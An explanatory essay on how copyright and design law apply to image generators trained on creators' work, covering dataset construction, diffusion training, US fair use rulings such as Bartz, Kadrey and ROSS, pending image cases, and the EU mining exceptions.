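# How copyright and design law apply to generative AI that learns from or imitates creators' work

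## What copyright and design rights protect, and how image generators are made

An image generator is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Developers build one by training a neural network on millions or billions of existing pictures and their captions. Many of those pictures belong to illustrators, photographers and picture agencies who never agreed to this use. The resulting disputes rest mainly on copyright and design rights. Copyright protects drawings, photographs and other creative works against copying. Design rights protect the appearance of products, such as the shape of a chair or the cut of a coat. Both long predate image generators, so courts have had to work out which steps in building and using a generator count as copying, and what those steps copy.

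### What copyright covers

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects "original works of authorship," including pictorial and graphic works, once someone has fixed them in a tangible form. Drawing an image on paper or saving it as a file meets this requirement.

Copyright law sets a lower standard for "original" work than the everyday word suggests. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a publisher had copied 1,309 listings from a Kansas telephone company's white pages, including four fictitious entries that the company had planted to catch copyists. The copying was clear, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the publisher. It held that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity, and that an alphabetical list of names lacked even that. Almost any drawing meets this standard. A work doesn't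 have to be novel, so two poets who independently write the same poem each have a copyright. Hard work doesn't make a work original, so the telephone company's labour in gathering its listings gave it no copyright in them.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a copyright owner has the exclusive rights to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works, such as adaptations. Anyone else who does one of these things needs permission or a defence. Under the reproduction right, even a version with many changes can infringe if it remains substantially similar to the protected parts of the original.

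The statute does not protect ideas, concepts or methods, however well an author has expressed them. Suppose an illustrator draws foxes in raincoats in thin brown ink. Her copyright covers the particular foxes she drew, including their poses, outlines and arrangement on the page, but not the idea of a fox in a raincoat or the use of brown ink. The Supreme Court in *Feist* regarded this limit as the purpose of the system rather than a gap in it, because later authors need ideas to build on. The line between idea and expression is hard to draw, though. Much of the dispute over image generators is about an artist's manner of drawing, which lies somewhere between a finished drawing and the bare idea of a fox in a raincoat.

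To win an infringement case in the United States, a claimant must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The second requirement involves two separate questions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set them out in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over whether Led Zeppelin had taken part of the song "Taurus". The first is whether the defendant copied the work or created something similar independently. Claimants seldom have a witness to the copying, so they usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share similarities that suggest copying. Similarities in unprotected material also count at this stage, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explained in a note on the case, because they can be evidence of copying. The second is whether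 the defendant took enough protected expression for the copying to be unlawful. Courts call the necessary likeness "substantial similarity".

With image generators, the answers to the two questions often differ. A developer who downloads a drawing has plainly copied all of it, so the dispute turns to defences. Infringement is harder to prove for a picture the finished generator produces. The claimant may be able to show access by finding her drawing in the training data, but she must also show that the new picture contains her expression and not merely her subject or style.

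### Designs, and national borders

Copyright protects clothes only in part. When Congress rewrote the copyright statute in 1976, the House committee responsible for the bill explained that a drawing keeps its protection when it is printed on fabric. Copyright does not protect the shape of a useful article, however attractive, unless the shape contains an element that can be identified separately from the article's use, and then it protects only that element. The committee's examples of useful articles, in the notes to the U.S. Code, include a car, a food processor and a "ladies' dress".

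Design rights cover much of what copyright leaves out here. A design right protects the look of a product, including its shape. Owners normally get one by registration, although some countries also grant one automatically. In the United States, the registered right is called a design patent. The tests for whether a rival product is too similar differ from each other and from copyright's substantial similarity test.

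All of these rights are national. An illustrator has an American right against copying in America, a British right against copying in Britain, and so on, rather than a single copyright she can enforce worldwide. Most countries belong to the Berne Convention, the copyright treaty of 1886, but Congress has declared that the treaty takes effect in American law only through American statutes.

The place where copying happens matters because the AI industry rents its computers wherever they are cheap. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), in the High Court of Justice in London, began partly as a claim that Stability AI, the English company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had copied millions of photographs to train it. Getty, a picture agency, dropped that part shortly before closing submissions, accepting that there was no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom. The judge,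 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, remarked in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) that Getty might be able to bring such a case wherever the training had happened. The claim would have faced the same problem even if both companies had been English, because it depended on where the copies were made.

### An illustrator and three users

An invented case helps test the rules. An illustrator has 300 drawings on her website and sells a dress printed with one of them. A company downloads the drawings without asking her and trains an image generator on them, along with many other pictures. Three people then use the generator. The first asks for a picture in her style and gets a new scene that could pass for her work. The second gets a near copy of one of her drawings. The third generates a picture of a dress with the same cut as hers but without the drawing.

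The illustrator's drawings are original works on any reading of *Feist*, and copyright still covers the one printed on the cloth. The cut of the dress will probably have to rely on design rights, at least in the United States. The facts leave open which countries the company, the users and the illustrator are in, because the answers differ by country.

### Collecting the pictures

Making a picture with an image generator involves many more parties than *Feist*, which concerned one publisher and one book. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a "generative-AI supply chain", a series of stages. At each stage, companies or users make choices with copyright consequences. The law may apply to the copies made for training, the trained model, the pictures it produces, and what users do with those pictures.

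Making an image generator usually starts with a list of links to images. The best documented list is LAION-5B, which LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg, announced in March 2022. All versions of Stable Diffusion in the Getty case were trained on parts of it. The paper *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the list was built. The team began with Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of around three billion web pages roughly every month. They searched the pages' code for images with alt-text, the hidden caption that screen-reading software reads aloud to people who cannot see the picture. About 300 small cloud computers downloaded the images. The team discarded tiny files and captions of under five characters, then scored the remaining pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture. They removed English pairs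 scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26. This last filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

About 2.3 billion of these have English captions. Another 1.27 billion have captions whose language the software could not identify. Those often show products or places, so they presumably include many shop photographs of clothes. An illustrator who captions her drawings carefully for blind visitors and search engines also makes them better training material.

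The published dataset contains no pictures. Each entry gives a picture's web address, caption, dimensions and CLIP score, along with estimates of whether it is pornographic or watermarked. One professor therefore told the U.S. Copyright Office that LAION had never downloaded image files. The Office replied that, by LAION's own account, its developers had downloaded the images and then discarded them. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the pictures again from the original sites, so at least two organisations, possibly in two countries, copy each picture before training begins. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using LAION-5B in its existing form only for academic research. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, along with a commercial website for using it.

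Engineers call the second round of downloading "materialisation". Stability said in the Getty case that it stored a copy of each picture on Amazon's cloud service, retrieved the pictures during training, and made temporary copies in the memory of the graphics processors that did the calculations. All of these are training copies, and the analysis under American law is clear for most of them. The Copyright Office considers that downloading, moving, converting and filtering pictures clearly engage the reproduction right, even if the files are later deleted.

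Only the briefest copies leave real doubt about whether they count as copies under American law, which requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration". A federal appeals court held in 1993 that software loaded into a computer's working memory met this requirement when it stayed there long enough for a technician to read it. Another held in 2008 that a buffer did not meet it when it kept each fragment of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds. Pictures in a graphics processor might or might not meet it, depending on the hardware and software. This may not matter much, because complete copies are also kept in storage.

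### Training, and the weights it leaves

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a type of network that makes pictures by removing noise. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) still describes diffusion as the dominant method for turning text into images. Some systems instead predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, and others combine the two methods.

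The design behind Stable Diffusion comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Their aim was to save computing power. Most of the data in a digital picture records detail too fine for anyone to notice, so they first run each picture through an encoder, which compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The program then adds a random amount of noise to the grid, something like the static on an old television, and gives the noisy grid to the network together with the caption. The network has to predict the noise. Its error, averaged over many pictures, is

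L = E ‖ ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y) ‖²

Here zₜ is the compressed picture with noise added, t is the step, which sets the amount of noise, and y is the caption. The program added the noise ε, and ε̂ is the network's guess at that noise. E stands for the average, and L would be zero if every guess were perfect.

The network's guess depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. After each small batch of pictures, a standard procedure called stochastic gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Once the network has processed every picture, the developer may run the whole set again.

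Both sides in the Getty case agreed that any single picture has limited influence on the model, because it competes with the other pictures in its batch and the weights change most consistently where many pictures share a pattern. On that account, 300 drawings among a few billion pictures would leave little trace. The exception is a picture that appears many times in the training data, for instance because fans and shops have reposted it. The experts thought duplication was the main cause of memorisation, which is a model's capacity to reproduce a training item closely.

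Training produces a file of weights. For the first public versions of Stable Diffusion, this file was 3.44 gigabytes, while the LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes with its pictures downloaded. Divided evenly among the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures, the file has less than one byte for each, so it cannot hold all of them. It could still hold some, because a network does not necessarily spread its capacity evenly.

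Whether the weights are a copy of the training pictures is therefore a separate legal question from whether the developer made copies while producing them. In November 2025 the High Court of Justice held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law. The following month, a judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of that phrase (Tobitt, 2025).

The answer matters most when developers give the weights away. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion's first public weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and run the generator on a home computer. If the weights do contain a protected drawing, each download makes another copy of it in the user's country. Stability also offered access through its own website, DreamStudio, which ran on computers outside the United Kingdom, so British users received pictures but not the weights. Hosting also lets the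 developer block prompts, which it cannot do once users have the model on their own computers. Stability blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing pictures, and Getty then dropped its claim about outputs, having largely got what it wanted.

### Outputs and what users do with them

To make a picture, a user types a prompt. The program starts from a grid of random noise, and the network removes a little of the noise at a time, using the prompt as a guide. A decoder then turns the grid into an image. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture. The program doesn't use the training pictures at this stage, so the company could already have deleted them.

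Substantial similarity starts to matter here. The second user's near copy may infringe the illustrator's reproduction right even if a court were to excuse every training copy, while the first user's new scene may take only her style. Training can also be unlawful when the outputs don't infringe, so a court has to judge each stage on its own facts.

How people use their generated pictures affects which rights are involved. Keeping the near copy on a laptop involves only reproduction, while printing it on 500 tote bags and selling them adds distribution and probably public display. The gap between generating an image and selling a product is wider for the third user, because the generator produced only a picture of a dress and no dress has been made yet.

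Some users also train the model further. The High Court noted that expert users who download Stable Diffusion can do this with their own data, a process called fine-tuning. An admirer of the illustrator, or a competitor, could collect her 300 drawings and train the model further on those alone. Every batch would then consist of her work, so her drawings would no longer share their influence over the weights with billions of other images. This could happen without the knowledge of the company that built the original model. The user makes the new training copies and the new set of weights wherever the user's computer is, and can post the weights online for others to download.

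## Whether training is fair use in the United States

The company that copied the illustrator's 300 drawings for training needs a defence under American law. Developers rely on fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four statutory factors. Judges apply it case by case, and nearly all their rulings on AI training concern books and legal summaries. Illustrators have to argue from those rulings for now. The artists' class action against image companies began in January 2023, and the court won't reach fair use before September 2027.

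### The four factors and *Warhol*

The statute tells courts to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the four factors together, and the defendant has to prove fair use. Copying a creative work counts against fair use more than copying a factual one, and copying a whole work usually counts against it too. The purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original work tend to decide the outcome.

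To assess the purpose of a use, the Supreme Court has asked since 1994 whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original and doesn't merely replace it. Some lower courts came to treat almost any new meaning or look as enough, until *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 so that an artist, Andy Warhol, could use the photograph as the reference for one illustration. Warhol went on to make a series of portraits from it. In 2016, after Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing.

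The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith. The foundation had licensed the portrait for the same purpose as she licensed her photographs, to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. Warhol's new style and message did not outweigh this shared purpose. A client alert on JD Supra describes the resulting test as a balance between how commercial a use is and how far its purpose differs from the original's. The justices ruled only on the 2016 licence and left open whether other uses of the portraits, such as hanging them in a museum, might be fair.

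Both sides in the AI cases now cite *Warhol*. Developers argue that it requires courts to judge training separately from the finished model's output. Copyright owners cite it to argue that new expression does not justify a use when the result serves the same purpose as the original.

Developers combine four claims to argue that training is fair use. They say that training uses works for a different purpose from their authors', and that the copies stay inside the developer's systems. They also say that even if the finished model's output competes with authors' works, it copies nothing protected from them. Finally, they argue that authors can't count lost training fees as a harm, because authors are entitled to those fees only if training isn't fair use. Courts have now considered each claim at least once.

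### Whether training has a different purpose

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the maker of the chatbot Claude, gave developers their best ruling on the purpose factor of fair use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022, mostly from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it turned to buying printed books, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put both the pirated and the scanned copies in a central library that it meant to keep forever, and engineers picked books from it to train Claude's models.

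Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative. The models had mapped statistical relationships between fragments of text to write new text, and he compared this to a reader learning to write. He reasoned that authors can charge for a copy of a book, but that charging someone each time she remembers it or draws on it would be "unthinkable". He assumed, as the authors argued, that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. That did not change the result, because software filtered the models' output before it reached the public, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had got through. He added that the case would be different if it had.

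The remaining factors mattered less. The U.S. Copyright Office's digest of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, records that the nature of the works counted against Anthropic because the company had chosen them for their expressive qualities. Alsup accepted the copying of whole books because training reasonably required a lot of good text and no copies reached the public. On market effect, he thought the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works.

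The Justice Department has since adopted much of this reasoning. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the litigation against OpenAI, argues that a developer copies articles so that a model can learn statistical patterns, while journalists write them to inform or entertain readers. The law professor Matthew Sag, who calls this kind of copying "non-expressive use", points out that similar arguments succeeded for search engines and plagiarism detectors, which also copied whole works but did not normally show them to anyone.

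The weak point in this argument is the claim that training is "non-expressive". Alsup himself wrote that Anthropic prized well-written books because customers wanted Claude to write well. It could have paid staff writers to produce good examples, but chose not to. In its report on training, the Copyright Office doubted that a developer can learn how authors choose and arrange words without using their expression. It also rejected the comparison with human readers, because people keep only imperfect impressions of a book, while a developer makes perfect copies that a machine can analyse almost instantly.

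The Copyright Office did not rule out fair use for AI training. It thought that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but that how transformative it is depends on what the developer builds. A model trained on one kind of work to make more of that kind, for the same audience, would be modestly transformative at best. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's note *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation* describes the Office's May 2025 text as a pre-publication version. The Justice Department has told the court in the OpenAI litigation that the text deserves no deference.

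Copyright owners think Alsup got *Warhol* wrong. The Copyright Alliance, which represents them, objected in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that he had also passed too quickly over market effect. The complaint has some merit, because he described in detail what the models do but gave little attention to whether people would use their output in place of the authors' books.

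### Pirated copies and the $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic won on training but still paid heavily, because Alsup treated the central library as a separate use. He found it fair to scan purchased books, since each digital copy replaced a paper one and nobody outside the company received it, but not to keep millions of pirated books as a permanent, general-purpose library. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company used the copies for training and immediately discarded them. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule because Anthropic had kept its copies, so a company that deleted its copies right after training could still contest the point.

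American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a trial over millions of files could have ruined Anthropic. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Mills overstates the settlement's significance by calling the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. Alsup had already found the training fair, and Anthropic paid to settle the claim over its pirated library. The settlement also does not bind other developers or copyright owners outside the case.

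Alsup considered the source of a copy separately from the training, but other judges may not. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), a proposed brief in the OpenAI cases, treats the source as part of market effect rather than as a separate use. Either way, *Bartz* helps the illustrator less than it would help a novelist, because she put her drawings on an open website, and a company that downloaded them there did not use a pirate library. She might have a stronger claim over copies the company took from other sites, where fans or shops had reposted her work without permission.

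### Whether it matters that the copies stay inside

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* shows that copying works for training isn't always fair use, even when the output contains nothing protected, though readers of *Bartz* could conclude otherwise.

ROSS Intelligence was a start-up whose search engine answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, the established service, whose editors write "headnotes", short statements of the points of law in each opinion. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each memo had a legal question followed by four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and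 the passage labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question.

The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, the memo's question was so similar to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could have doubted the copying.

ROSS's system returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which have no copyright, and did not generate text, so users never saw a headnote. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had left fair use to a jury in 2023, but two years later he reversed himself and ruled against ROSS. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, found that ROSS had used the headnotes to build a rival legal research tool. Critics thought that he had not explained why earlier cases on hidden copying didn't protect ROSS. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS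 Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found little to distinguish the case from those earlier ones, except that ROSS found opinions for users much as Westlaw did.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld his decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first by an American appellate court on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms switched. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that ROSS conceded at the hearing that "at some level" the two products were the same to a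 user.

Two advocacy groups drew opposite conclusions. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did a disservice to fair use and misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Merger plausibly applies to headnotes because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) treats the ruling as a warning to the whole generative AI industry.

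Madigan has a point, because a developer can no longer assume that hidden copies are harmless. But the facts were unusually bad for ROSS. It took material from a single competitor to build a replacement for that competitor's product, whereas a general-purpose model draws on millions of sources and has many uses. Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's decision because ROSS's system was not generative, and the Third Circuit was careful to note that fact. The same court had found in April 2026 that an online service could probably republish technical standards word for word, because it did so to tell the public what building codes require. In summarizing its *ROSS* holding, the court mentioned only direct competition and similar purpose, although Mills reports the decision as a rule that training is never fair where a licensing market exists or is emerging.

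### Whether competition without copying is a harm

ROSS competed with the company it had copied from. Most image and language models compete with authors less directly, by making it cheap to produce new works of the same kind. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same California court as Alsup, considered this kind of competition two days after the *Bartz* ruling.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate sites. Midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that Meta first sought licences from publishers but gave up. Judge Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative. The authors argued that it harmed the market for their work because Llama could reproduce pieces of their books and because they had lost licence fees. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that he called both arguments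 "clear losers". Even when given prompts designed to make it reproduce their books, Llama produced no more than 50 words from any of them.

He then set out market dilution, the theory he thought they should have used. A model can produce millions of works using very little of the time and creativity the originals took. Even if none of these works copies anything, they could crowd human authors out of the market. Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge* quotes his worry that this might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He dismissed Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because a child who learns to write can't flood a market. He expected authors to win many future cases on this ground.

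These authors lost because they had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). The judge's remarks on dilution are therefore dicta, comments that did not decide the case and do not bind other judges. The Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory the month before.

The Justice Department attacked Chhabria's reasoning at length. Its lawyers argued that a genre is an idea, so a new detective novel that takes no protected expression from an older one causes no harm that copyright law recognises, even if it takes readers away. They said that, on Chhabria's logic, the writer Joan Didion would have infringed Ernest Hemingway's copyright with everything she published, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how his sentences worked. The example supports their argument in principle,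 but it doesn't answer Chhabria's point about scale, because Didion was only one writer.

The disagreement depends on whether training and outputs are separate uses or one. If training is a separate use, it doesn't substitute for the original works, because nobody reads the training copies. If training and outputs form a single commercial use, the outputs are part of its effect on the market. Both sides can find support in the law. *Warhol* requires courts to look at a specific use, but the statute refers broadly to the effect on a work's "potential market" or "value", and the Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen if everyone did as the defendant did.

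Sag agrees with the Justice Department about dilution but thinks the Department separates training from outputs too sharply. Suppose a developer trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels, and it reliably produced new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. Sag argues that it would be very artificial to ignore those stories when judging the training. That seems right, and it gives claimants a way to use evidence about outputs without proving dilution. But it only helps them if the model reproduces protected expression often and in ordinary use.

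### Whether a lost licence fee counts

If developers had to pay for training, authors would earn licence fees. Counting the loss of those fees as market harm looks circular, because the court has yet to decide whether authors have the right to charge them. Chhabria rejected the argument for that reason. In a 1994 case about an oil company that photocopied journal articles, the federal appeals court in New York partly avoided the circularity by counting lost licence fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

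AI companies now sign licensing deals, so copyright owners argue that a market for licensing training data exists. Judge Bibas agreed in *ROSS* that the copying had harmed a potential market for AI training data. The Copyright Office thought the availability of licences should count against unlicensed use. Even in *Bartz*, Judge Alsup observed that Anthropic might have reached licensing agreements with publishers if the employee acquiring its books had kept talking to them.

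Sag replies that deals for valuable collections don't create a market for everything else. Collecting societies manage millions of musical works, he says, but nobody could license the billions of items needed to train a leading model. The Justice Department took no position on whether such licensing is feasible. It argued that fees would leave training to the largest technology companies, which concerns policy more than authors' losses. Chhabria had already rejected Meta's similar suggestion that making developers pay would be against the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

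### Lyrics and news articles

Two groups of cases could soon change the law on this question. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics that Anthropic used to train Claude. Judge Eumi Lee refused them an early injunction in March 2025, writing that they were asking her to define a licensing market while "the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled" (quoted in Brittain, 2025).

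Both sides have since asked Judge Lee to decide the question. The publishers' motion covers the lyrics of 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks these lawsuits. The publishers challenge Claude's outputs as well as its training, whereas the *Bartz* authors did not challenge outputs. Anthropic answers that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's outputs.

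Lee seemed open to that defence on 21 October 2026, when she said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. She had not ruled on fair use for the 499 songs by the end of October. On 4 November a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

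The other group combines lawsuits by authors and news publishers, including *The New York Times*, against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that Judge Sidney Stein in New York had not yet ruled on the parties' fair use motions, and that publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

Dozens of outsiders have asked to file briefs. The Wikimedia Foundation thinks that training the models was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) notes that the image company Midjourney and the video company Runway, both defendants in the artists' class action, filed together in support of OpenAI. Stein's decision will not bind the California judges hearing the image cases,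 but they will read it.

### What changes for pictures

A language model can translate a letter, correct an email or find an error in a computer program, so its purpose differs from a novel's in obvious ways. An image generator mostly makes pictures, which can fill the same space in a magazine as an illustrator's drawings. That is close to the shared purpose that led the Supreme Court to rule against the Andy Warhol Foundation. The Copyright Office's report gives a similar example, in which a model trained on recordings to make new recordings competes for the same listeners, whereas one trained to remove unwanted noise serves a more distinct purpose.

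Developers can answer that the foundation sold a portrait based on one recognisable photograph, while most generated pictures are not based on any particular drawing. They can also cite a 2007 decision in which a federal appeals court held that Google could copy photographs to make thumbnails for its image search. Alsup cited that case and noted that the thumbnails served only as pointers to the full pictures. Generated pictures do not direct viewers to the illustrator's website, which weakens the comparison.

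The nature of the works also differs between text and images. The Justice Department wrote that language models learn "vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge", and nobody owns facts or grammar. Pictures contain facts too, such as how a fox's ears sit, how light falls on wet cloth, or what a car looks like. But a developer usually wants drawings as much for how their makers drew them as for what they show. This difference probably won't decide a case by itself. The nature of the books also counted against Anthropic, even though two of the three authors wrote non-fiction, and Anthropic still won on training.

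Illustrators' best argument against fair use may be that AI competes with their work. Chhabria listed images first among the things with which AI could flood the market. The Justice Department, arguing for fair use, said that training benefits small publishers because they could generate a picture for an article "which otherwise might require a photographer or license". An illustrator's lawyer could cite that statement as evidence that AI images replace sales.

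Proof would still be hard. Based on Chhabria's opinion, the Mass Law Blog suggests that future claimants must show that the defendant's model makes full-length works in their genre, that those works reach the market at scale, and that readers choose them over the originals. An illustrator would not need to show that the model makes full-length works, because a single generated picture is already a finished product. She would need evidence about commissions, such as statements from former clients that they now use a generator. She would also have trouble proving that the use of her work caused the harm, because a model trained on billions of images would compete with her just as well without her 300. She could respond that the Supreme Court asks what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and that a model trained without any unlicensed drawings might be a much weaker competitor.

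Licensing is also further along for pictures than for most text. Stock agencies such as Getty have sold rights to photographs for decades, with captions and prices attached, and a developer can license millions of them in one deal. This weakens the claim that licensing is impossible, at least for the pictures that agencies control. But no agency controls nearly as many pictures as there are in LAION-5B. The argument is also weaker for illustrators without an agency, and whether a licensing scheme could include them is more a question for legislators than for judges.

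Finally, Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* relied on the filters between Claude's models and its users. Stability cannot enforce such filters on the early models whose weights it released. A judge who follows Alsup closely might be more likely to find fair use for a hosted image generator than for a downloadable one, even if the two companies trained on the same pictures.

### Where the image cases stand

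The newest image case is *EVOX Productions v. Stability AI*, filed in July 2026 in a federal court in California. EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, is suing Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face. It says the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion included about 104,000 of its photographs. On 12 October, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss EVOX's claims, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

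Stability argues that training a general-purpose image model on the photographs was fair use as a matter of law. That is an ambitious request at this stage, because a judge normally accepts the facts in the complaint and has no evidence yet about the market. EVOX also seems to have a strong claim on licensing, because its business is selling rights to its photographs. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model, and DeviantArt says it only used the finished model in its own service.

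Stability's argument that EVOX sued too late may be more dangerous for EVOX. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and Stability says the claim over training missed that deadline because Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. Courts in California generally start the clock when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have, so the parties can dispute when a photographer should have searched a list of billions of links. If Stability wins this point, many illustrators who have not yet sued over the first versions of Stable Diffusion will be too late to do so, even if courts later decide that the training was not fair use. They could still bring new claims over newer models trained with new copies of their work. The hearing on the motions is scheduled for 11 January 2027.

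The artists' class action, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is older and further along. The artists are suing Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and argue in part that the trained model is itself a copy of their work. Expert reports are due from 8 December 2026. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September Judge William Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing, where he could rule on fair use without a trial, to 29 September 2027. He will consider on the same day whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class. This was the second delay of about three months in a year, and he told the parties not to expect another. He has not set a trial date. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, in a case where Getty's watermarks play a large part.

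## Exceptions for data mining in Europe, Japan and elsewhere

Fair use lets American judges excuse kinds of copying that Congress never considered, but European judges have much less discretion. A 2001 EU directive lists the exceptions that member states may make to a copyright owner's rights, and later directives have added a few. Under this "closed list", a court that finds unlicensed copying must rule for the owner unless one of the exceptions applies. Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts American AI developers, who may have a general defence, with European ones, who depend on specific exceptions for text and data mining, which allow copying works to analyse them by computer.

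A closed list of exceptions hasn't yet made results easier to predict for AI, though it should, because a developer can check a set of conditions instead of guessing how a judge will weigh the four fair use factors. The EU wrote its mining exceptions in 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion came out, and courts are still working out what the conditions mean for image generators.

### The two European exceptions

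Both exceptions are in the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. It defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, museums and libraries, that mine works for scientific research. A research organisation must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Copyright owners can't opt out of Article 3, and a contract term that forbids such mining has no effect. The organisation may keep its copies for research, including to let others verify its results, but must store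 them securely.

Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies that mine for profit, but its conditions are stricter. Owners can opt out. Miners may also keep copies only as long as the mining requires, so a permanent library like the one Anthropic built from scanned books would be hard to justify under it.

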